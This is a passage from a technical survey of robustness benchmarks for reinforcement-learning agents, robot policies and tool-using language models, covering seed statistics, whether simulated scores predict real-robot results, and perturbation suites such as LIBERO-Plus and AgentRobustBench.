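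For the humanoid, Chen and colleagues sorted the 31 test conditions by their position relative to a reference training range. Two were nominal, six were inside the range, 18 were on its boundary and five were beyond it. Such labels are easy to add and would make the main comparison much easier to interpret.

### Seeds and averages

The noisiest scores in RRLS come from HumanoidStandup, where M2TD3's normalised worst-case score is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 3.32 over ten seeds. Much of that spread comes from the normalisation, which divides by the difference between M2TD3's and TD3's returns. On HumanoidStandup this difference is only 7,324 points, about a tenth of M2TD3's return, so ordinary variation produces a large normalised standard deviation. Before normalisation, the standard deviation of M2TD3's return was 34% of the mean on HumanoidStandup and 60% on Walker, but Walker's normalised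 standard deviation is only 0.63.

Unscaled returns don't settle the comparison either. M2TD3 beat domain randomisation on HumanoidStandup by 7,014 points, but the two methods' standard deviations were 24,317 and 30,049. If the true gap is that size, each method would need about 120 seeds for the gap to be twice its standard error.

Few teams run close to that many. For a normally distributed score, a 95% confidence interval from five seeds extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean. Ten seeds reduce this to 0.72 and 100 seeds to 0.20. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) settled on ten seeds for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, after seeing intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly beyond that. Ten is a sensible compromise, but intervals may still be too wide to separate two methods even after they stop narrowing quickly.

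To test how misleading small samples can be, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs and recalculated the usual summary, the median over games. With only a few runs, the median varied so much that at least one published ranking was probably reversed. Comparing medians reliably required roughly 50 to 100 runs.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends several tools for teams that can't do many runs per task. One is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. If eight runs score 10, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 200, the ordinary mean is 75 and the interquartile mean is 65. The interquartile mean would still be 65 if the lowest run scored −300 instead of 10, so it can hide the failures that a robustness benchmark should detect. Jordan and colleagues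 prefer measures that include the worst results when the aim is to find algorithms that work reliably on every task.

A performance profile avoids the problem by showing the whole distribution. For each score τ, it plots the fraction of runs that score above τ. In the example, seven-eighths of the runs score above 50 and one-eighth above 100. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is clearly better, but curves often cross. For a robustness comparison, the left side of the plot matters most because it shows how often a method fails.

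Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap to calculate an interval for any of these summaries. A program randomly draws as many runs from each task as the task has, allowing repeats. It then recalculates the summary, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, this was only 40–50% for one method whose paper had claimed an improvement.

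Chen and colleagues used a stratified bootstrap for their pooled and paired gains, with five seeds per method and task, which may be too few. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs on each of 26 games but were too narrow with three. Jordan and colleagues ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks to learn the true averages almost exactly. When they drew small samples from these runs, bootstrap intervals often missed the true averages. They advise against relying on these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task.

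The two findings are compatible because Jordan and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. A benchmark that ranks 20 methods also makes many comparisons at once, so their standard is probably more relevant. Small differences between methods in RobustRLlib are therefore best treated as unresolved.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that finding the best algorithm reliably can take hundreds or thousands of seeds, which most teams don't have the compute to run. This may be slightly too pessimistic for robustness benchmarks. Running RobustRLlib's eight online algorithms on six tasks with 100 seeds each would take 4,800 training runs, or very roughly 5,000 GPU-hours if each run takes an hour. Eight GPUs could finish that in about 26 days, and Omi and colleagues used nearly 200 times as much compute. Tasks with humanoids or camera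 images would need much more, though.

Scores also depend on the choice of tasks, and running more seeds wouldn't change that. Omi and colleagues found that subsets of their datasets, each about as large as an established benchmark, could produce sharply different rankings. In each half of RobustRLlib's main comparison, three of the six tasks involve robots that walk, run or hop, so locomotion makes up half of the score if the tasks are weighted equally.

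Jordan and colleagues suggest running more experiments that test how an algorithm works instead. Only 35% of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed from a 2022 conference included such experiments, while 91% ran benchmarks. ATLA-SA-PPO would be a good subject because it combines an adversary, a smoothness penalty, a memory and extra training, and RobustRLlib's scores can't separate their effects. Adding these to PPO one at a time on a single robot would show which of them makes the agent robust, and would take far fewer runs than a full ranking.

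### A better way to report results

Teams could make comparisons much sounder by publishing one row for each combination of trained policy and perturbation configuration. Each row would contain the unscaled return, the policy's nominal return, the physical size of the perturbation, the number of training steps, and whether the perturbation was inside the training range. RobustRLlib's main comparison would need about 11,000 rows, which fit easily in a spreadsheet. Readers could then apply their own reference returns, leave out tasks they don't care about, or look only at the worst results.

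The authors would still have to summarise their results. They should compare each method with its own base learner, trained for the same number of steps, and calculate the ranking with at least two sets of reference returns. If two methods swap ranks when the reference returns change, as agents A and B did above, the authors should report which tasks each one is better at instead of naming an overall winner.

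## Do scores in a perturbed simulator predict performance on real machines?

An engineer who chooses a robot's controller by its robustness score assumes that agents ranking higher under simulated perturbations also rank higher on hardware. Nobody appears to have tested this assumption for the rankings in RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium or RobustRLlib. Testing it would be difficult for many of their tasks, since robots like the Hopper and HalfCheetah have no standard physical version. The nearest evidence comes from studies that ran the same policies in a simulator and on a machine. Most of these studies tested only a few policies, and some of those policies learned by imitating human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning.

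### Measuring agreement

To test the assumption, researchers freeze a set of policies, run each one in the simulator and on the real machine under matching conditions, and compare the two lists of scores. The Pearson correlation is 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Either can be 1 even if every simulated score is 20 points too high, so a simulator with a large performance gap can still be useful for choosing between policies.

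Neither correlation measures how much real-world success would be lost by relying on a wrong ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest difference in real success rate. They then average these differences over all policies.

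Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real attempts. If the simulator swaps the top two, the Spearman correlation is 0.5 and the mean maximum rank violation is 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two instead, the correlation is still 0.5, but the violation is 0.30, because the simulator now ranks a policy that usually fails above one that usually works.

A high correlation can also come from differences in difficulty between tasks rather than differences between policies. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for transfer from humans to robots, calculates correlations over 16 method-task pairs because ranks among the four methods on any one task are unstable. But suppose methods A and B score 80 and 90 on an easy task in simulation and 90 and 80 in reality, then 10 and 20 on a hard task in simulation and 20 and 10 in reality. The simulated scores favor the wrong method on both tasks, yet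 the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.96.

In a robustness benchmark, perturbed scores must also predict real performance better than nominal scores do. Strong policies tend to do well everywhere, so perturbed scores could correlate with real performance even if the perturbations added no information.

### Shortcuts through simulated walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a room in 3D, copied it into a simulator called Habitat, and sent nine navigation agents to the same goals in the real and simulated rooms. They had trained all nine with a version of PPO, varying the sensors and the simulator settings. The 405 runs on a small wheeled robot took about 40 hours.

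Under the settings of a 2019 competition, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. A score that also rewards short paths correlated better, at 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of agents still changed order between simulation and reality.

Much of the problem came from simulated collisions. The simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the agents had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped. With sliding turned off and motor noise set to zero, the correlations rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and five pairs changed order.

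Kadian and colleagues found these settings by trying combinations on the same nine agents, so the agreement would probably be weaker for new agents. With only nine agents, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.88 is also wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.97.

The simulator predicted real performance best without motor noise, even though the noise model came from measurements of this type of robot. This complicates the case for perturbation suites, though the team suspects that the noise model didn't match conditions in their room. But for each of the three sensor types, the agent trained with full noise did better on the real robot than the one trained with half as much (0.74 against 0.59 with a depth camera, for example). Each of these comparisons is between single agents.

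### Robot arms in altered scenes

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a simulator that copies two existing robot set-ups. On three tasks, simulated and real success had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 across six policies. Three of the six were snapshots of a single model at different stages of training, including the very beginning, and any reasonable simulator should distinguish them.

The team obtained the 0.92 correlation by matching the simulated scene's appearance to photographs of the real one. When they instead averaged each policy's score over many randomly altered scenes, the correlation fell to 0.78. That average is similar to the average-case score of a perturbation suite. However, the real tests also used the ordinary scene, so the matched version had an advantage.

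They also tested whether simulated changes hurt a policy as much as real ones. In both simulation and reality, new camera positions and table textures hurt performance a lot, while lighting and extra objects had little effect. Patterned tables lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points in reality and 24 in simulation, and plain coloured tables lowered it by 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation.

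Their most convincing test used simulation to predict a weakness before anyone had seen it on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference.

Later results have been mixed. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between its simulator scores and the results of 752 real attempts at picking up objects. *AutoEval* (2025) found that a policy called Open-π₀ did very badly at moving a toy eggplant in SIMPLER but had a high success rate on the real robot.

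The closest test of the assumption is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). It compares five policies that take camera images and written instructions, using 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones on nine tabletop tasks. The researchers applied four types of perturbation in both places and calculated a Spearman correlation for each:

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording of instruction | New objects | Average |
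|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These figures are rough because, with five policies, a random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. But some errors were large. When the researchers changed the scene's appearance, the policy that came second in VLA-Arena came last on the real robot.

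The simulators also differed in which type of perturbation hurt performance most. On the real robot, new objects hurt it most and changes in appearance least. REALM matched the real robot on both, but in VLA-Arena, changes in layout hurt performance most. Someone who used VLA-Arena to decide what to fix first would therefore have worked on layout instead of new objects.

### A boat that collects floating waste

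In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a small PPO policy in one simulator to control a 1.35-metre catamaran that collects floating rubbish. They then ran matched tests in a second simulator and on open water. Each of the 14 test conditions used the same 15 goals in both places, making 210 simulated and 210 real trials. The conditions disturbed the policy's observations, its actions and the boat's dynamics, separately and together.

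Here are seven of the conditions. Energy is the total motor effort per metre of distance to the goal.

| Condition | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Energy, simulated | Energy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Position readings 100 ms late | 15 | 15 | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Camera error of up to 50 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 15 | 14 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
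| Moderate off-centre load | 15 | 15 | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Strong thruster, load and camera disturbances together | 15 | 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 |
| Policy trained without the motor's command limit | 14 | 11 | 58.5 | 64.4 |

Across all 14 conditions, simulated and real energy use correlate at about 0.97, and across the 12 conditions that used the main policy, they correlate at about 0.95. The simulator therefore predicted well which conditions would make this controller use the most energy. These correlations don't show whether the simulator would also rank different controllers correctly, which a benchmark has to do.

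Some of the agreement also came from the test design, because the team used software to apply the same delay, camera error and thruster weakness in the simulator and on the boat. The load was the only physical change they had to model, and the simulator predicted its effect less accurately. The moderate load raised energy use by 9% in simulation and 25% on the water.

The last row of the table covers a second policy. The boat's microcontroller limits how fast motor commands can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The team trained this policy without the limit, and it swung from side to side on the way to its goals. The test simulator correctly ranked it below the first policy, but only because the team had discovered the limit in earlier experiments and added it to the simulator. Without the limit, varying the mass, drag and sensor noise would probably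 not have exposed the problem.

In a separate test, the main policy steered towards real bottles detected by the boat's camera. It collected 35 of 40, and the other five needed manual recovery, mostly because they had drifted out of the search area.

### A video game seen through a camera

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap physical test for the "autonomous internet of things" (networks of sensors, computers and actuators that act without a human). An agent plays the Atari game Breakout in one of three settings. In simulation, it receives the game's own images, and the game waits for each move. In the "real-world input" setting, it watches the screen through a camera, but the game still waits. In the full real system, it plays on another computer through an electronic keyboard, and the game doesn't wait.

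The team trained one agent in each setting for 10 million steps. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, the simulation agent scored 11.6, the camera agent 0.65 and the full-system agent 0.49, each in its own setting. Because each score comes from a different agent, the results compare how well an agent can learn in each setting but don't directly test transfer.

The team also tested this directly by moving the simulation agent into the other two settings. It scored 0.006 with the camera and 0.02 on the full system, which is close to random play. Zhou and colleagues report a fall of 1,160%, which is the difference in points on the human scale. The agent lost about 99.8% of its original score. The camera alone was enough to cause this, although its images were only slightly blurred, dark and distorted.

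Training on real images didn't make the other agents robust either. When the team shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, both fell to about 0.02. Simulated shifts and blur might easily have exposed these weaknesses. But nobody scored the agents under such perturbations first, so the experiment can't show whether a robustness score would have predicted the failures.

### Effects that have no parameter

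Perturbation suites mostly change named parameters such as mass and friction. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) examine what such changes leave out. They show that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to keeping the nominal robot and adding an extra torque at its joints:

nominal dynamics = motor torque + τ(s; p)

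Here, s is the robot's state and p is the list of changed parameters. For example, a robot with a heavy thigh moves as if the thigh had its normal mass and an extra torque acted on it. This torque depends on the leg's angle and acceleration. The simulator's formulas determine which patterns of torque are possible. If they don't model springs in the joints, no choice of mass or friction will make the joints springy.

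The team's method replaces parameter changes with torques from a small neural network. The network gets new random weights at the start of each episode and never learns. It turns the robot's current state into extra torques, so the policy trains against a huge variety of state-dependent errors. They compared this with ordinary domain randomisation and with random forces that don't depend on the state, using a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The main robustness results were:

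| Test | Randomised parameters | Random forces | Network torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, wider parameter ranges | 89.5% succeeded | 77.9% succeeded | 98.4% succeeded |
| Simulation, soft rough ground and altered feet | all 3 policies fell within 6 seconds | 2 of 3 fell within a minute | none fell |
| Real robot, soft gym mat | all fell | some fell | none fell |

All three methods worked about equally well on the laboratory floor. On the mat, every policy trained with randomised parameters fell, although this method had beaten training with random forces in the test with wider parameter ranges. The simulated test with soft ground ranked the methods in the same order as the mat test.

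The test with wider ranges favoured domain randomisation because it varied many of the parameters that only that method had trained on. Cha and colleagues say the test's friction range, 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal, is far outside the training limits, but it lies within the range of 0.6 to 1.4 that they list for domain randomisation. The test therefore mostly measured how well each method handled changes to the simulator's own parameters.

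In another simulated test, the team added springs to the joints and told the robot to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Average speeds were 0.00 for randomised parameters, 0.06 for random forces and 0.36 for network torques. This supports the argument that parameter changes don't cover springy joints, but the baseline may have been weak, since the policies trained with randomised parameters walked at only 0.42 metres per second under nominal physics, half the speed of the new method. All these results come from one robot and a few training seeds.

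### Proxy, stress test or parameter test

Some researchers treat a perturbed simulator as a proxy for reality. The results from SIMPLER and the boat support this when the simulator copies a particular machine and scene, and the perturbations are similar to changes the machine will encounter. They don't justify the same confidence in a general suite whose robots and ranges don't match any particular machine.

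*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes using simulation as a stress test. The simulated swarm robots would be less capable than the real ones and their environment harsher, so that success in simulation may be enough for success in reality. This works only if the simulation is harsher in every respect that matters. The humanoid policies trained with randomised parameters usually coped with wider parameter ranges, but they still fell on a gym mat.

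A more cautious version of this view is that a stress test can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that a policy is safe. This seems mostly right, although a policy can also fail in simulation without failing on the real machine, as Open-π₀ did. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), real robots did better than their simulated versions on one task, apparently because they had a protection layer, missing from the simulation, that made them slow down and turn away from each other.

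Scores from today's general perturbation suites are probably best read as measuring only how well a policy tolerates changes to the simulator's own parameters. They are still useful to an engineer, because a policy whose performance collapses when its simulated motors are 10% weaker is worth checking on hardware before anyone relies on it. But a small lead in average score is weak evidence that one policy will outperform another on a real robot.

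### Calibrating severity to hardware

Calibration means choosing the size of a perturbation from measurements of the machine. One method is to replay the same commands in simulation and on hardware and compare the responses, which *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for diagnosing errors in simulated dynamics. Li, Hsu and colleagues used recorded movements in this way to fit the stiffness and damping of a simulated arm's joints. When the task was picking up a can, the mean maximum rank violation was 0.03 with their best fit and 0.07 and 0.10 with two worse ones. More accurate physics therefore ranked the policies better, at least on this task.

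A team would set severity levels by repeating the measurements with different battery charges, floors and copies of the robot. If motor strength varied between 0.85 and 1.05 times nominal, a test at 0.9 would represent ordinary use and a test at 0.6 would represent a fault. The team could also weight each condition by how often it occurs, instead of weighting every grid point equally.

In the boat study's field trials, camera detections were usually within 10 pixels of the correct position. The 5-pixel test was therefore within the normal range of error, and the 50-pixel test was at five times the usual limit. A policy that passes the 50-pixel test has a comfortable margin for this kind of error.

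Calibration can also show that a simulator lacks an effect. If no combination of mass, friction and damping reproduces the recorded motion, widening the ranges of those parameters probably won't help. The team could then look for the missing mechanism, as Batista and colleagues did when they measured the signals going to their motors. If the team can't find it, they could train and test with state-dependent torques at least as large as the unexplained error.

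Using measured values in the simulator doesn't guarantee better predictions, as we saw with the navigation robot's motor noise. A team should therefore calibrate the simulator with one set of policies and check its rankings on another, using nominal scores as the baseline. Testing ten new policies under four physical conditions, with 20 attempts each, would take 800 runs. At six minutes per run, the time Kadian and colleagues needed, that is 80 hours on one robot, or two working weeks.

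## Do perturbation suites work for vision-language robots and tool-using language models?

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but researchers can still freeze them and test them under perturbations, as they would a Hopper policy. Changes to the physics can still affect performance, but so can changes to the images or the instruction. If someone moves the camera, a cup that hasn't moved appears in a different part of the image, and the model has to produce the same reach as before.

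### A battery and two robot arms

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. The model receives 14 joint readings and images from three cameras. The team varied eight factors at three or four levels each, using the same specification format as for the Hopper. This is the image-based policy mentioned earlier, which kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. Level 2 of the delay and command noise matches measurements from the physical robot.

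The strongest blur changed the image by only 13%. A brightness change altered the same images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance, probably because it left the edges of objects visible. How much a perturbation changes the pixels is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms performance.

These scores measure how closely the simulated arms tracked a recorded demonstration, not whether they inserted the battery. A policy would lose points for inserting the battery by a different route, but might keep most of them if it followed the demonstration and narrowly missed the slot. The results also come from one model on one task.

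### From The Colosseum to LIBERO-Plus

Larger tests of this kind began earlier, with robot arms that do everyday tasks. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 20 simulated tasks under 14 kinds of change. Success fell by 30–50% under individual changes and by more than 75% under several at once. Adding objects to the table and changing the target object's colour or the lighting reduced success most. Its leaderboard ranks models by percentage change in success, so it has the same weakness as retention scores.

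Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks that the best models had almost solved. They built 10,030 altered versions, covering seven factors, and tested ten models. Here are the success rates of four, in per cent:

| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
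| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The four models perform almost equally on the ordinary tasks but very differently on the altered ones. A wrist camera helps a lot when the outside camera moves, but partly because the test doesn't alter the wrist camera.

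Camera changes reduced performance far more here than in The Colosseum, and lighting changes reduced it less. The ranges tested could explain much of this. Pumacay and colleagues turned their cameras by only about 3 degrees, whereas Fei and colleagues moved theirs 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away. The models also differed, so the two suites don't show which change is worse in general.

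Fei and colleagues sorted their tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four reference models succeeded. Tasks at the same level are therefore comparably difficult across factors, at least for those four models.

They also tested whether disturbances make each other worse. They ran OpenVLA-OFT under six kinds of change, singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials each. Their measure is a covariance, but its sign depends on a simple comparison:

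success with both × success with neither, against success with A only × success with B only

Suppose a model succeeds 96% of the time normally, 72% under change A and 64% under change B. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 48% of the time under both changes together (0.72 × 0.64 / 0.96 = 0.48). Actual success rates under combined changes were consistently lower than this method predicts. This is good evidence that the changes interact harmfully, although it covers only one model.

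### Robust because it isn't listening

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, perhaps because the models pay little attention to it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They then changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the soup anyway.

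A model that ignores an input is perfectly robust to changes in it, so a robustness test needs a partner test in which the change should alter the behaviour. *Colosseum V2* (2026) could be used to build one, because its 19 perturbations include replacing the instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random words or nothing. Completing the original task after receiving another task's instruction would be a bad sign, because it would show that the robot had ignored its user.

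### Better scores and remaining gaps

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall success rate from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but from a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so the camera result mainly shows that a model can learn the kinds of change it is tested on.

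Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for a model trained only on the official demonstrations, and 96.2% from new starting poses, where none of the ten models from 2025 had exceeded about 50%. Moved cameras are still difficult for many models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that six recent models averaged 58% success under camera changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the best ordinary score of the six, scored only 40%. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that did no worse when the instruction was reworded, because a separate planner handles the language, but succeeded only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera.

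*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the robot's own hardware. It keeps the LIBERO tasks fixed and varies 11 properties of the set-up, such as camera mounting, motor gain, control rate and worn gripper pads. Each property has five levels, mostly in physical units. The team confirmed that every condition was solvable by checking that either one of the models or a controller with knowledge of the fault had succeeded in it. Across eight models, average success fell from 93% to 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest.

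At the middle of the five noise levels, noise in the arm's reported position had almost no effect on average success (93.1%, against 93.2% without it), although one model, X-VLA, lost about 5 percentage points on average over all five levels. Most of the models apparently locate the arm from camera images. But when the same noise went to the low-level controller that moves the arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96% to 47% at 2 centimetres. A full description of a sensor-noise test therefore has to specify which part of the system reads the sensor.

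Cui and colleagues also tested the model that Fei and colleagues trained on altered scenes. It beat ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the outside camera changed, but the two were within 2 percentage points on everything else. Training on altered pictures did not help with faults that don't appear in the pictures, such as a miscalibrated arm.

These tests cover one simulated arm and one fault at a time. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) combines changes to images, wording, joint readings, execution and environment in one suite of 22 perturbations, and pairs each altered run with an unaltered one. It also found that models with high scores on ordinary tests did much worse under perturbation. Perturbation suites work well for robots because it is usually clear where a change enters the system and how large it is physically, and researchers can check whether the task is still possible.

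### The same scheme for language models that use tools

A tool-using language model answers a request by calling software. Asked to schedule lunch, for example, it outputs the name of a calendar tool and the details to enter. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, treat this as a decision process in which the model sees only part of the state. The hidden state includes the user's intention and the condition of each service. The observation is the conversation, the list of available tools and any earlier results, and an action is one tool call. They sort 22 types of perturbation into four groups:

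| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | the user types "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" |
| Action | 6 | the list contains two tools called AddAgenda, one with the wrong parameters |
| Reward | 6 | the user wants a cheap option, and a tool with "Budget" in its name has a description that lists a higher cost |
| Transition | 6 | the first call returns a message that the tool timed out |

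The team linked each type of perturbation to a reported fault in real software or to published research. They applied the perturbations to 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks to make 3,522 altered tasks, and tested 21 models. Fixed rules score each answer, with no language model as judge.

The table gives six models' accuracy on unaltered tasks, then the loss in percentage points for each group. Sizes in the model names are in billions of parameters.

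| Model | Unaltered | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| ToolRL-3B | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| ToolRL-DR-Full-3B | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Losses averaged about 40 points for reward perturbations and 30 for transition perturbations, but less than 5 for observation perturbations. Larger models weren't reliably more robust: LoopTool-32B lost more than LoopTool-8B under both reward and transition perturbations. All 21 models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

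The small observation loss is an average over typos and three kinds of paraphrase. Typos alone lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, while the paraphrases usually lowered it very little.

The reward loss is harder to interpret because two of the six types of reward perturbation change the correct answer. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model correctly calls `country_info.capital`. The altered version adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` and accepts only that one. The model calls the original tool again and scores zero, although the question gives it no reason to switch. These two types make up about 41% of the reward tests. Without them, LoopTool-8B's loss falls from 43 points to about 31. On three of the other four types, o4-mini lost only 10 to 16 points.

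The comparison also mixes different sets of tasks. The unaltered score covers all 199 tasks, but 51 of them have no action or reward versions. MUA-RL-32B scored higher with most kinds of duplicate tool than on the unaltered tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the duplicates helped the model tell tools apart, but an easier mix of tasks could produce the same result. Comparing each altered task with its own original would show whether the task mix explains the higher scores.

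### Training on altered tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation. They used the published reinforcement learning method for ToolRL-3B but replaced its roughly 4,000 ordinary examples with altered ones. These covered the observation, action and reward types but no transition errors. The last row of the table shows the resulting model, ToolRL-DR-Full.

Its reward loss was 26% smaller than ToolRL-3B's, and its accuracy on unaltered tasks was about the same. Its transition loss was also 27% smaller, which is more surprising because it had never trained on a failed call. Failures on these tests fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the model gave up without making another call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose slightly. Training on confusing tasks seems to have made the model more likely to make another call after one fails.

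Repeating a failed call is the right response to some errors but not all. The benchmark gives full credit for repeating the correct call, even after a message that the user's credentials are invalid or expired. A model that asked for new credentials would score zero, although that may well be more sensible. If a payment tool times out, a second call could pay the bill twice.

A further experiment measured how well the training carries over between groups. Training only on observation and action changes raised accuracy on reward tests from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included reward changes raised it to 30.3%. Some of the benefit therefore transferred, but training on the kind of change being tested helped more. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs, so repeated runs would make both results more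 convincing.

### Where the comparison with control breaks down

The four groups match their robotics counterparts less closely than their names suggest. Changing the reward after training can't affect a Hopper's behaviour, because the policy never receives the reward as input. AgentRobustBench's reward perturbations do affect frozen models, because they change the tool names, descriptions and sometimes the request in the models' input. In the robot scheme, they would count as observation perturbations. Duplicate tools are a mixed case, since they change both the model's input and the choices available to it. Software that altered a tool call after the model had made it would be a closer equivalent of a faulty motor.

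The results therefore show that models cope well with paraphrases and moderately well with typos, but they don't show that models cope with misleading inputs in general. The tests also include no adversary that searches for the most damaging wording, so they are closer to adding random noise to a Hopper's sensors than to training an attacker against it.

Distance from nominal is also hard to measure for text. Gravity at 0.8 times its normal value is clearly further from nominal than gravity at 0.9, but paraphrases have no such scale. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity in meaning between 196 altered texts and their originals from 1 to 5, and the averages for the four types of alteration ranged from 4.72 to 5.00. These ratings help check that the request hasn't changed, but they don't measure severity. Counting changed words wouldn't work either. One rewrite changed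 only "standard deviation" to "variance measure", which could make a model enter the variance, 4, where the tool needs the standard deviation, 2. Robots have a version of this problem with blur and brightness, but blur can at least be ordered from weak to strong.

An uncertainty set is also hard to define without a scale. A researcher can specify friction from 0.1 to 3.0 and divide the interval into a grid, but can't list every reasonable way to phrase a request. A "worst case" over 22 types is therefore only the worst of those 22. Zhou and colleagues identify eight kinds of failure that the list leaves out, including tools that return plausible but false data, tools that report success without doing anything, and hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output.

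Finally, testing robustness requires knowing the correct behaviour. Pumacay and colleagues define a perturbation as a change in the inputs that leaves the right action for each input the same. Their own suite doesn't always fit this definition, since a heavier object can look identical to a lighter one but need a stronger push. With language, a small change to the request or the tools can alter what the user wants, so someone has to recheck the correct answer for every altered task.

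The parts of perturbation suites that researchers can count or time carry over best. Researchers could vary the number of failed calls before a tool recovers, the delay before it responds, or the number of similar tools in the list, and test every combination within stated limits. Zhou and colleagues have started to do this with ToolRL-3B, which recovered from a single timeout 47.7% of the time but from repeated timeouts, up to three in a row, only 14.6% of the time.
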